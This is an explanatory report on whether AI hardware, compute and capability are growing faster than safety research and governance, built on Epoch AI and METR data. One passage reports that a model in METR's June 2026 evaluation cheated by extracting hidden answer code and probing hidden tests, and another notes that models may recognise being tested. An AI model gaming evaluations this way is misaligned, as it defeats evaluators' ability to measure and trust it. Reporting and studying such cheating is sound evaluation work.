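# Whether AI hardware and capability are advancing faster than safety research and governance

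## What it means to say that AI is outpacing safety

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety is the effort to make AI systems behave as intended and to prevent serious harm from them. Many researchers, officials and company leaders believe that computing power and the abilities of AI systems are growing faster than the research and rules that should keep those systems safe. This view contains several claims that people often treat as a single claim, and evidence for one of them may have no bearing on another.

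### Chips, compute and training

An AI chip is a processor that does huge numbers of simple arithmetic operations at once, which is most of the computing a modern AI system needs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, counts chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Because these chips differ in speed, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 and a chip twice as fast counts as two. Developers wire many chips together into clusters, and by 2025 the leading clusters held more than 100,000 chips and cost billions of dollars, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

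"Compute" means the computing work that goes into training or running AI, or the chips available to do it. The work is measured in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations, and Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2025) uses this unit to compare systems. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. An H100 chip can perform up to 989 trillion operations per second in a common number format, which comes to at most 3.56 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour, as the technical guide *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026) calculates. Real workloads fall short of that maximum.

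An AI model is a very large set of numbers that determines which output follows from which input. Training adjusts those numbers until the outputs improve. Developers usually start with text, images and code that people have produced, then train the model on tasks by trial and error. Our World in Data defines training compute to include both the initial training and later fine-tuning. Where a developer keeps the total secret, Epoch AI can estimate it from the type and number of chips and how long they ran. For example, 10,000 H100s running for 30 days provide 7.2 million chip-hours, which at 40 percent of the chips' maximum speed comes to about 10²⁵ FLOP. Running the finished model for users takes more compute for as long as the company offers it.

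### Capability, safety research and governance

Capability is what an AI system can do, regardless of whether anyone uses it that way or whether it is safe. A model that could write a computer virus has that capability even if it refuses every request for one, and the refusal is a matter of safety. Developers measure capability mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. No single score describes a model well, because a system may excel at hard tasks and fail at easier ones. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls such ability "jagged".

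Safety research is work on understanding and testing AI systems, making them behave as intended, and making them resist misuse. Alignment is the part of safety research concerned with getting a system to pursue what its developers and users intend. Governance consists of the laws, standards, company policies and agreements that constrain how people build and use AI. Safety research overlaps with both product development and governance. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. Designing a test for dangerous knowledge is research, but the test becomes part of governance once a law requires it.

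Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at the AI company Anthropic, distinguishes three abilities in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026): developing new levels of capability safely (safety progress), tracking and forecasting the danger (risk evaluation), and holding development back when safety requires it (capability restraint). An earlier Carlsmith essay compares AI developers to explorers in a dark cave, where touching patches of slime releases poison gas. The explorers have a lamp that melts the slime harmlessly (safety progress) and a weak flashlight for finding it (risk evaluation), and they can stand still until they have cleared the way (capability restraint). Safety progress helps little if developers cannot locate the danger, and neither safety progress nor risk evaluation helps developers who will not hold back.

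### Three claims that people run together

Different claims about AI outpacing safety are easily merged. In a Newsweek opinion piece, *AI companies shouldn’t wait for failure to build safeguards*, Wray (2026) writes that safeguards "are falling behind" and, one sentence later, that people build powerful systems faster than they establish rules for them. As evidence, Wray cites a rise in recorded AI incidents and the scarcity of published results on safety benchmarks. Safeguards, rules, incidents and test results are separate things, and any of them can improve while the others get worse.

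The claim about inputs is that chips and money for AI grow faster than the staff and funds for safety research. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) lists computing power, data and engineering talent as the main inputs to AI. Inputs are attractive to argue about because people can roughly count them, but a budget doesn't show what the spending achieved.

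The claim about results is that AI capabilities are growing faster than methods for making AI systems safe and verifying that they are. The claim includes verification because a developer may be unable to show that a model is safe even when it is, and an unsafe model may pass every test. According to the United Nations panel, passing a test may prove little because a model may have memorised the answers or may recognise that it is being tested, and because the companies being evaluated largely design the evaluations themselves.

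The claim about institutions is that rules arrive after the systems they are meant to govern. Dickinson (2026) writes in the UN News article *AI explained* that AI "is moving faster than governments can keep up". The gap here is a delay, measured in months or years. Part of the delay comes from what the UN panel describes as an evidence dilemma. Officials want evidence before they act, but by the time the evidence exists, it may be too late to act.

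Even careful speakers combine these claims. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said in the United Nations (2026) press release accompanying its report that capabilities are outpacing "both scientific understanding and governments’ ability to adapt". Both claims may be true, but each needs its own evidence. A legislature could promptly pass a law requiring tests that do not work. Rules could also come years late for a kind of system that turns out to be harmless. A company with a hundred engineers for every safety researcher might still have safe models if making them safe were easy.

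### Why growth rates cannot settle it

A small group can grow quickly in percentage terms while adding few people. Imagine a company with 1,000 people working on capability and 10 on safety. Over a year, the safety team doubles to 20 while the capability staff grows by 30 percent, to 1,300. Safety has grown more than three times as fast, but the company has added 300 people to capability and only 10 to safety. The company and its critics could therefore use accurate figures to support opposite conclusions about whether safety is keeping up.

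Yearly additions are also easily confused with total stock. If the world has 10 million H100-equivalents and manufacturers ship another 10 million in each of the next two years, the stock doubles to 20 million and then grows by half to 30 million, even though sales growth in the second year is zero. In safety research, the papers published in a year are an addition, and the methods that work on today's models are the stock. Safety methods go out of date, just as chips wear out or become too slow to be worth their electricity. A benchmark can no longer show which model is better once every model scores nearly full marks. A safeguard for a chatbot may do little for an agent, a system that acts on its own with tools such as a web browser or an email account. Counting all the safety papers ever written would therefore overstate the stock of usable methods.

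Compute is measured in FLOP or H100-equivalents, capability in test scores, and safety research in people or dollars. Expressing growth in percentages doesn't make these quantities comparable, so a 300 percent increase in compute can't be meaningfully compared with a 30 percent increase in safety staff.

Doubling compute does not double ability. Suppose that a model's score on some test rises by 10 points with every tenfold increase in training compute:

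score = a + 10 × log₁₀(compute)

where a is a constant. Doubling the compute then adds 10 × log₁₀(2), or about 3 points. A model that scored 50 now scores 53, so a 100 percent rise in compute has produced a 6 percent rise in the score. Those 3 points might be trivial, or they might be what the model needed to finish a whole job without help. Nor is the percentage for the score a fact of nature. If a model goes from 40 right answers out of 100 to 60, its score has grown by half, while its errors have fallen by a third. The FLOP count has a weakness of its own, since some operations are more precise than others and Our World in Data makes no adjustment for that.

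Doubling the number of safety researchers does not double safety. New researchers may need years to become useful, repeat each other's work, or have to wait for the same chips. But a small team can also have a large effect if one good idea protects every model a company releases.

Even if compute could be converted perfectly into capability and staff into safety, it would still be unclear how much more safety each additional unit of capability requires. One more unit of capability could require no additional safety, or ten more units of it.

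### The coverage ratio

What people want to know is whether the safety they have is enough for the systems they have. Let S be the safety achieved: the protection that developers, users and governments have in place and can show to work. Let N be the safety needed at the present level of capability, meaning the protection that would bring the risk of serious harm down to an acceptable level. With both in the same unit, the coverage ratio is S/N. At 100 percent the protection suffices. If S grows over a year by a fraction s and N by a fraction n, then

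new coverage = old coverage × (1 + s) / (1 + n)

and coverage falls whenever n is larger than s. In other words, the gap widens when N grows faster than S. Compute and headcount do not appear in the formula. They matter through their effect on S and N.

A simple way to measure N and S is to count hazards, treating them all as equally serious. N is the number of ways current AI systems could do serious harm unless someone guards against them, and S is the number of those that have a working safeguard. The table starts with 100 hazards, 60 of which have safeguards, and follows two imaginary years.

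| | Start | Fast-growing research | Slow-growing research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers | 500 | 1,000 | 525 |
| Hazards that need a safeguard (N) | 100 | 200 | 110 |
| Hazards with a working safeguard (S) | 60 | 90 | 72 |
| Coverage (S/N) | 60% | 45% | 65% |
| Hazards without a safeguard | 40 | 110 | 38 |

In the fast-growing case, the field doubles its staff and produces 50% more safeguards. But companies have meanwhile released agents that can spend money and send messages, and the number of hazards has doubled, so coverage falls. In the slow-growing case, the field hires only 25 people, but one of their methods happens to work against a dozen hazards. New models add only ten hazards, so coverage rises.

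The ratio of safeguards to hazards can also be misleading. If the number of hazards doubled from 100 to 200 and the number of safeguards rose from 60 to 130, coverage would improve from 60 to 65 percent, but the number of hazards without a safeguard would rise from 40 to 70. The world would then be more dangerous, assuming each hazard without a safeguard carries the same chance of disaster.

N can also grow because people trust a better system with more. Suppose a bank lets an AI agent make 1,000 payments a day and accepts one serious error in 1,000 days. The agent needs a failure rate of one in a million. When a new model cuts the failure rate to a tenth, the bank lets it make 100,000 payments a day. Keeping errors as rare as before now requires a failure rate of one in 100 million. The required rate has fallen by a factor of 100 and the actual rate by a factor of only 10, so coverage has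 dropped to a tenth of what it was. The computer scientist Boaz Barak takes a similar view in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026). He argues that more capable models are also better aligned, but that the improvement is still too small for the higher stakes that come with their capability.

Carlsmith's earlier essay contains a forerunner of this ratio. It defines a developer's "capability frontier" as the most powerful system the developer has built or released, and its "safety range" as the most powerful system it could build or release safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range, which corresponds to coverage of at least 100 percent. Carlsmith calls this a toy model and notes that it omits, among other things, the many dimensions of capability and the differences between developers. The same cautions apply to S/N. For example, the industry-wide average could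 be high even if one careless company had almost no coverage.

Researchers can't measure S or N directly, so they use proxies, and each proxy needs an argument that links it to S or N. The incident counts that Wray cites would rise if safeguards were getting worse, but they would also rise if more people used AI or if more users reported failures.

### Who makes the claim, and who doubts it

The 40-member UN panel makes the claims about results and institutions, and applies them to the present. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,386 employees of AI companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, is more conditional, warning of "a real risk" that capability accelerates beyond people's ability to understand or control it. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wants companies to slow down so that risk prevention "has time to keep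 up". Sam Altman of OpenAI has said that development may need pacing while society hardens itself, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Several well-known opponents object to the remedy more than to the diagnosis. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, would rather discipline AI companies through product liability than through an approval regime, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued for running "as fast as you can", according to a Guardian report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Barak accepts that there is a gap but doubts that a pause is feasible. A more basic doubt concerns N, the safety needed. Anyone who thinks that AI development is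 safe by default will set N so low that the present effort already covers it.

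## How fast AI hardware and computing power are growing

Computing power is the easiest AI input to measure, and most of the available figures come from Epoch AI. Its *Trends in AI* dashboard, last updated on 5 November 2026, lists growth rates ranging from 1.49 to 5 times a year. The rates differ so much because they measure different things: how good chips are, how much computing power companies buy, and how much of it a developer uses for one model.

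| What is growing | Growth per year | Doubling time | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49 times | 20 months | 2023 to 2025 |
| Computing power of the chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times | 9 months | since 2024 |
| Computing power of the largest data centre | 3.3 times | 7 months | since August 2024 |
| Training compute of the largest language models | 5 times | 5 months | since 2020 |

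### What a dollar buys

Performance per dollar is the computing speed a buyer gets for each dollar spent on chips. To estimate it, Epoch AI combines sales and prices for 24 types of chip:

performance per dollar = total speed of all chips sold in a quarter / total price of those chips

Popular chips therefore count more toward the average than excellent chips that few companies buy. Google's TPU v6e offers almost six times as much speed per dollar as an H100, partly because Epoch AI prices it at what Google pays its manufacturing partners. But most of the money goes to Nvidia, whose high margins lower the average. Speed here means the maximum operations per second on the specification sheet multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so a chip that does twice as many operations at half the precision doesn't count as faster.

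The performance per dollar of AI hardware, in constant 2025 dollars, grew by 49 percent a year from early 2023 to the end of 2025, based on a trend line through the twelve quarters (90 percent confidence interval, 36 to 66 percent). It grew by only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then by close to 100 percent a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

Estimates over longer periods are lower. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* puts the doubling time since the early 2010s at about 2.5 years, or growth of 32 percent a year. Memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic. According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), the speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips in 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.43 years between the mid-2000s and 2025, while the size of their memory and the rate at which they can fetch data from it doubled only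 every 3.3 to 3.4 years. A processor does no arithmetic while it waits for data, so real workloads may speed up less than the chips' specified arithmetic speed.

### How much computing power companies buy

The computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Chipmakers do not consistently publish unit sales, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates them from financial reports, analysts' estimates and news coverage. For Nvidia, Epoch AI takes the company's revenue from computing products ($102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025), divides it among chip models using the company's comments on its earnings, and then divides by each model's price to estimate the units sold. Most of the estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. They also count chips on delivery, which may be months before the chips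 are switched on.

In 2023 the same measure grew about sixfold, as companies rushed to buy the new H100 after OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth has therefore slowed sharply in percentage terms, though each year's additions are much larger than the last. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but it is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before sales of Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, are counted. Quarterly figures are also uneven. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, doubled the computing power it shipped between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Its third-quarter shipments totaled 2 million H100-equivalents, about a tenth of all the AI computing power that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025.

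H100-equivalents measure only arithmetic capacity, but running a trained model also depends on memory and communication between chips. Epoch AI now has an index that includes both. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that, on this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while arithmetic capacity grew 2.6 times. The usual measure may therefore understate how fast the capacity to use AI, as opposed to train it, has been growing.

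### Better chips or more money

The computing power that companies buy equals the dollars they spend multiplied by performance per dollar, so the growth rates multiply too:

growth in spending = 2.5 / 1.49 ≈ 1.7

Spending on chips would then be growing by about 70 percent a year. On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, more spending accounts for about 56 percent of the increase and better chips for 44 percent.

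The two rates cover different periods, however. The performance trend includes the flat stretch of 2023 and stops at the end of 2025, while the sales trend begins in 2024 and runs into 2026. Epoch AI's quarterly figures allow a comparison over the same dates. Between the first quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025, quarterly spending rose from $22.4 billion to $60.1 billion, a factor of 1.76 a year. Performance per dollar rose by a factor of 1.67 a year, so spending still grew slightly faster. But fitting a trend line through all eight quarters, instead of comparing the first with the last, reverses the order, giving 1.69 for spending and 1.83 for performance per dollar. The safest conclusion is that money and engineering have contributed about equally.

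### Why training compute grows faster than chip sales

Compute for the largest language-model training runs has grown about 5 times a year since 2020 (Epoch AI gives a range of 4 to 6), a roughly 10,000-fold increase over the whole period. The trend follows models that ranked among the top five by training compute when they came out. No chip has improved nearly that fast. In a breakdown of models since 2018, Epoch AI found that each year developers used 1.69 times as many chips per run, ran them 1.53 times as long, and had chips that were 1.41 times as fast, so faster chips account for only about a quarter of the growth. (The three figures multiply to 3.6, somewhat below the overall trend for the same models, because some models lack data for one or more of them.)

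Training runs cannot go on getting longer at this rate. Suppose a company wants the best possible model by a fixed date. An early start gives it more training time but commits it to older chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, a run of length L achieves an amount of useful training proportional to

L × e^(−gL)

which is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that training methods improve 3 times a year and chips 1.35 times, so g = ln(3 × 1.35), or about 1.4 per year, and the best length is about 8.6 months. Since 2020 the length of the largest runs has grown 1.4 times a year, which would bring them to the limit around May 2027, though the estimate ranges from August 2025 to September 2029. After that, developers would need to add chips faster to keep up the same growth in training compute.

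Growth in training compute is much slower if the lengthening of runs is left out. The computing power in use at any one time during the largest runs grew about 2.4 times a year, close to the 2.3-fold yearly growth in the world's stock of Nvidia chips, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. If the world's stock of chips grows 2.5 times in a year, a developer's share of it rises from 10 to 16 percent, and its longest run gets a quarter longer, then its largest training run can grow fivefold. Once runs stop getting longer, training compute can outgrow the world's chip stock only if a developer takes a larger share of it.

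The evidence for the fivefold trend is also weaker for the most recent models. The leading companies have mostly stopped disclosing how they train their models, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on closed models are limited after early 2025. On this limited evidence, the trend in training compute has apparently continued, while growth in chip sales, which are easier to track, has slowed.

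### How much the leading developers use

By the end of 2025 chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumes that chips take a quarter of a year to install, in which case about 16 million of them were running. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) has these central estimates of what five leading developers used at that time:

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range |
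|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The five developers' chips total 6.1 million, or 38 percent of the chips then running. If installation takes two quarters, only about 12 million chips were running and their share was about half. The rest of the world's AI computing power goes to smaller developers, models that anyone can download, and uses such as choosing which ads and videos people see.

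The estimate for OpenAI is one of the firmer ones because the company disclosed the electrical capacity it used: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted these figures into chips using the mix of chip models that Nvidia was selling. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (Epoch AI, 2026) also describes a separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill, which gives almost the same result, 1.64 million H100-equivalents.

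OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in those two years, or roughly fourfold a year, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. Its largest training runs could also use a larger share of its chips. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 served users, and in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, by Epoch AI's estimate. If linked together and run at 40 percent of their maximum 16-bit speed, all of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could have done that much computation in about eight days.

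But the world's supply of chips limits how much computing power any developer can use. Epoch AI gives an example in which Anthropic and OpenAI together start with 20 percent of the world's compute and grow fourfold a year while the total grows threefold. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as chip production. In its latest estimates, from November 2026, Epoch AI found that spending on compute was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, which suggests that their combined share is still rising.

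### Data centres and the seven-month doubling

Chips need buildings, cooling and electricity. Companies take about 2.1 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt, the usual benchmark for the largest sites and roughly the demand of a million American homes. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* lists times for individual projects ranging from 1 to 3.6 years, some of which were companies' own projections. Epoch AI dates the start of construction from satellite images and permits, and infers when power is on from company statements, cooling equipment and finished buildings. Where the evidence is incomplete, it assumes that a site starts operating 150 days after the roof is finished.

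The largest known AI data center is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have 3.7 million by January 2028. Because construction is slow and visible from space, outsiders can foresee much of the computing power that will be available over the next two years, but they can't foresee a new training method this way.

Sales of AI computing power are doubling every nine months, or growing 2.5 times a year. The often-repeated figure of seven months comes from an earlier Epoch AI estimate, based on data compiled in January 2026, that the total capacity of all the world's AI chips had grown 3.3 times a year since 2022. That estimate includes chips sold in earlier years and the surge of 2023, so it is too high to describe current sales. If sales keep growing at their current rate, the total stock will eventually grow at the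 same rate.

The record for computing power in a single data centre has also doubled every seven months since August 2024, Epoch AI found. The record for electrical capacity has doubled only every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. At these rates, computing power grows 3.3-fold a year and electrical capacity 2.3-fold. The ratio between them, about 1.4, matches the 40 percent a year by which leading chips have been improving in energy efficiency.

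### Capital spending in 2026

Most of the money comes from Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Oracle, which are known as hyperscalers because they run enormous networks of data centres. Their capital spending covers land, buildings and equipment as well as chips. FactSet (2026) expected the five to spend more than $690 billion in their 2026 fiscal years, while Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* lists $777 billion for 2026, up from $416 billion in 2025. Analysts have raised their forecasts as spending has grown. Wall Street's consensus for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion by July, according to The Next Web (2026).

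Epoch AI estimates that investment in AI data centres, hardware and networks equalled 1.4 percent of US gross domestic product in the first quarter of 2026, twice its earlier share.

### What could limit growth

Electricity is a smaller obstacle for the United States as a whole than public debate suggests. American AI data centres will need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts the upper figure at about 5 percent of US generating capacity and 2.5 percent of China's. It would be about half of France's capacity and 90 percent of Britain's. Local shortages are still possible in the United States, since each site needs a connection to a grid that can supply it. Gains in chip efficiency will not reduce demand. Chips' work per watt and work per dollar improve at about the same rate, so electricity use rises roughly in step with spending.

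Chip supply has been a tighter limit. Nearly all advanced AI chips come from one manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, which depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make most of the high-bandwidth memory that goes into each chip. In 2025 the shortages were in this memory and in advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor, rather than in the processors themselves, according to a March 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly cost of renting a chip had risen by about 30 percent that year, which is hard to explain unless demand was growing faster than supply. Engineers also have fewer easy gains left from lowering numerical precision, because common number formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4.

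The evidence on money is more divided. Epoch AI found that the five hyperscalers' capital spending was growing by about 70 percent a year and the cash from their operations by 23 percent. If those trends continued, spending would overtake cash around the third quarter of 2026. A company can spend more than its operations bring in, but it must then draw on savings, borrow or sell shares. In an article introducing a panel of executives from companies that rent out AI chips, The Information called capital the primary bottleneck and cited an estimate by Nvidia's Jensen Huang that a gigawatt of capacity can cost $50 billion.

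Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) comes to the opposite conclusion for the near term, using Anthropic as a test case. Investors committed nearly $50 billion in debt for Anthropic's expansion, which the company had announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. The lenders wanted protection, so Broadcom promised to cover losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stopped paying, and Google gave similar backing for the data centres. Lenders accepted 5.75 percent interest on most of the debt Broadcom backed, but asked for 8.5 percent on the $4.5 billion it did not back. The case shows that a fast-growing developer can raise such sums when its suppliers share the risk, but not what lenders would do if those suppliers ran into trouble at the same time.

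Money becomes a harder limit in later years. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers can no longer gain share, fourfold yearly growth in their compute would require total capital spending to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Only a dramatic acceleration of economic growth could pay for that. In an earlier analysis, *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, Epoch AI expected a slowdown sooner, because larger projects take longer to build and investors will want to see returns before each new step. The spending figures for 2026 do not yet show a slowdown.

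The forecasts in Vanguard's chart show capital spending rising to about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and staying close to that level until 2030. Given how far analysts had to raise their forecasts for 2026, this plateau may reflect their caution more than the industry's plans. Even if spending levels off, computing power will keep growing. If spending on chips stayed constant and performance per dollar kept improving at its recent rate, each year's new chips would provide about 1.5 times as much computing power as the previous year's.

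## How computing power becomes capability, and whether capability is accelerating

Developers turn computing power into capability in three ways. They train models with more compute, they find methods that achieve more with the same compute, and they let trained models compute for longer on each task. More training and longer computation need more hardware, while better methods need it mainly for the experiments that lead to them.

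### From chips to capability

A training method that reaches the same result with half the compute is worth as much as a second set of chips. Researchers therefore multiply the two and call the product effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency of the training methods

Training compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve threefold, so effective compute grows 15-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, about 40 percent of the growth comes from more and faster chips, 20 percent from longer training runs and 40 percent from better methods.

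The figure for methods is the least certain, because developers keep their methods secret. It also depends on the developer's goal. A company that only wants to match last year's best model can copy published methods and train on a stronger model's answers, so the compute it needs can fall by much more than a factor of three a year.

The compute a model uses while answering became important in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. A reasoning model writes intermediate steps, which can run to thousands of words, before it answers. Developers train it by reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems with checkable answers, and the training process strengthens whatever led to correct ones. Users can get better answers from the same model by paying for more computation.

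### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark can separate models only within a narrow range of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes Epoch AI's solution, which is to "stitch" many benchmarks together into one scale. The method treats a model's expected score on a benchmark as

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known results. Models that took several benchmarks reveal how much harder one benchmark is than another, so researchers can compare two models that never took the same test.

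The formula also explains why benchmarks become less useful for measuring progress as models improve. With a = 1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. One more unit of capability raises the score to 73 percent, a second to 88 and a third to 95. The third unit is as large an improvement in capability as the first but adds only 7 points, which random variation can easily hide.

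The result is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI sets its scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. Only differences between scores have meaning, as the website Globaia notes in its chart of the index. Old scores can shift by a few points when Epoch AI adds new results.

Epoch AI found that the highest score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. An improvement as large as that from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 takes 17 months at the faster rate and 40 months at the slower one. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026. By late October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 had scored 166, and Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were tied for first with a higher score (Mantell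 and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

Some pairs of models in Epoch AI's data show how much developers can improve capability without a larger model. The Chinese company DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and, a month later, R1, which it made by training the same base model to reason. V3 scores 133 and R1 scores 140, a gain equal to more than a year of progress at the rate for non-reasoning models. Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 31B, which is small enough to run on a single H100, scored 142 in April 2026. That is about the same as OpenAI's o1, the best model 16 months earlier. This comparison doesn't show how much training compute Google DeepMind saved, since a developer can train a small model on a lot of data.

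### Time horizons

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a more intuitive yardstick. It times skilled people on software tasks, has AI models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a 12-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a job that would take a skilled person 12 hours, though the model may finish it in minutes.

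METR's estimates of how fast the horizon doubles depend strongly on the period:

| Models released in | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| 2024 and 2025 | about 4 months | 8 times |
| 2025 only | about 3 months | 16 times |

The estimate for 2025 alone rests on few models, but progress in early 2026 was still faster than Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, expected. In January she predicted that the longest horizon, then about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and in March Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast was much too conservative.

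The 12-hour figure is itself imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's test suite contains few very long tasks, and for many of those METR has only a guess at how long a person would need. A horizon also describes a model that fails half the time. At a success rate of 80 percent, Opus 4.6 could handle tasks of only about an hour, according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

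The measurement became unreliable in June 2026, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, and in others it added code to its intermediate submissions to uncover the hidden tests. Its estimated time horizon ranged from about 11 hours to 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating, with a confidence interval of 5 to 11,400 hours, as reported in 新智元's *OpenAI曝作弊门！GPT-5.6创史上最高作弊率* (2026). The range from 11 to 270 hours spans about four and a half doublings, so at one doubling every four months, the treatment of cheating changes the result by as much as 18 months of progress.

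The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes METR's data and shows that different ways of handling uncertainty in the human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent. A systematic error in those times could still raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but multiplying every horizon by the same number would not change the growth rate. An error that grows with task length would change it. For instance, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, the human times for those tasks would be too short. The public data do not allow a test of this.

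By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update on public models, concluded that the capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

### The speed-up of 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) examined four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a fixed date, and checked how well each predicted the following six months.

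The first three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines, one for non-reasoning models and one for reasoning models, predicted best across them, with a sudden jump between the lines and a slope two to three times as steep for the reasoning models. Several steadily accelerating curves did almost as well, so we cannot tell from the data whether progress sped up once or has kept accelerating. The difference matters for forecasts because a single change of pace leaves safety researchers and governments with less time than they had expected, while continuing acceleration leaves them with less each year.

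WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change hard to detect. Still, the three measures that accelerated consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

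Growth in training compute cannot explain the change, because training compute apparently kept growing at its old rate after 2024 while the ECI began growing more than twice as fast. Growth in chip sales slowed, so a forecast based on chip sales alone would have predicted slower progress. Hardware still contributed, because reasoning models use far more compute when they answer, but the new training method made that extra compute useful.

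### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A second speed-up may have followed, this time because AI helps with AI research. The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had access to Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

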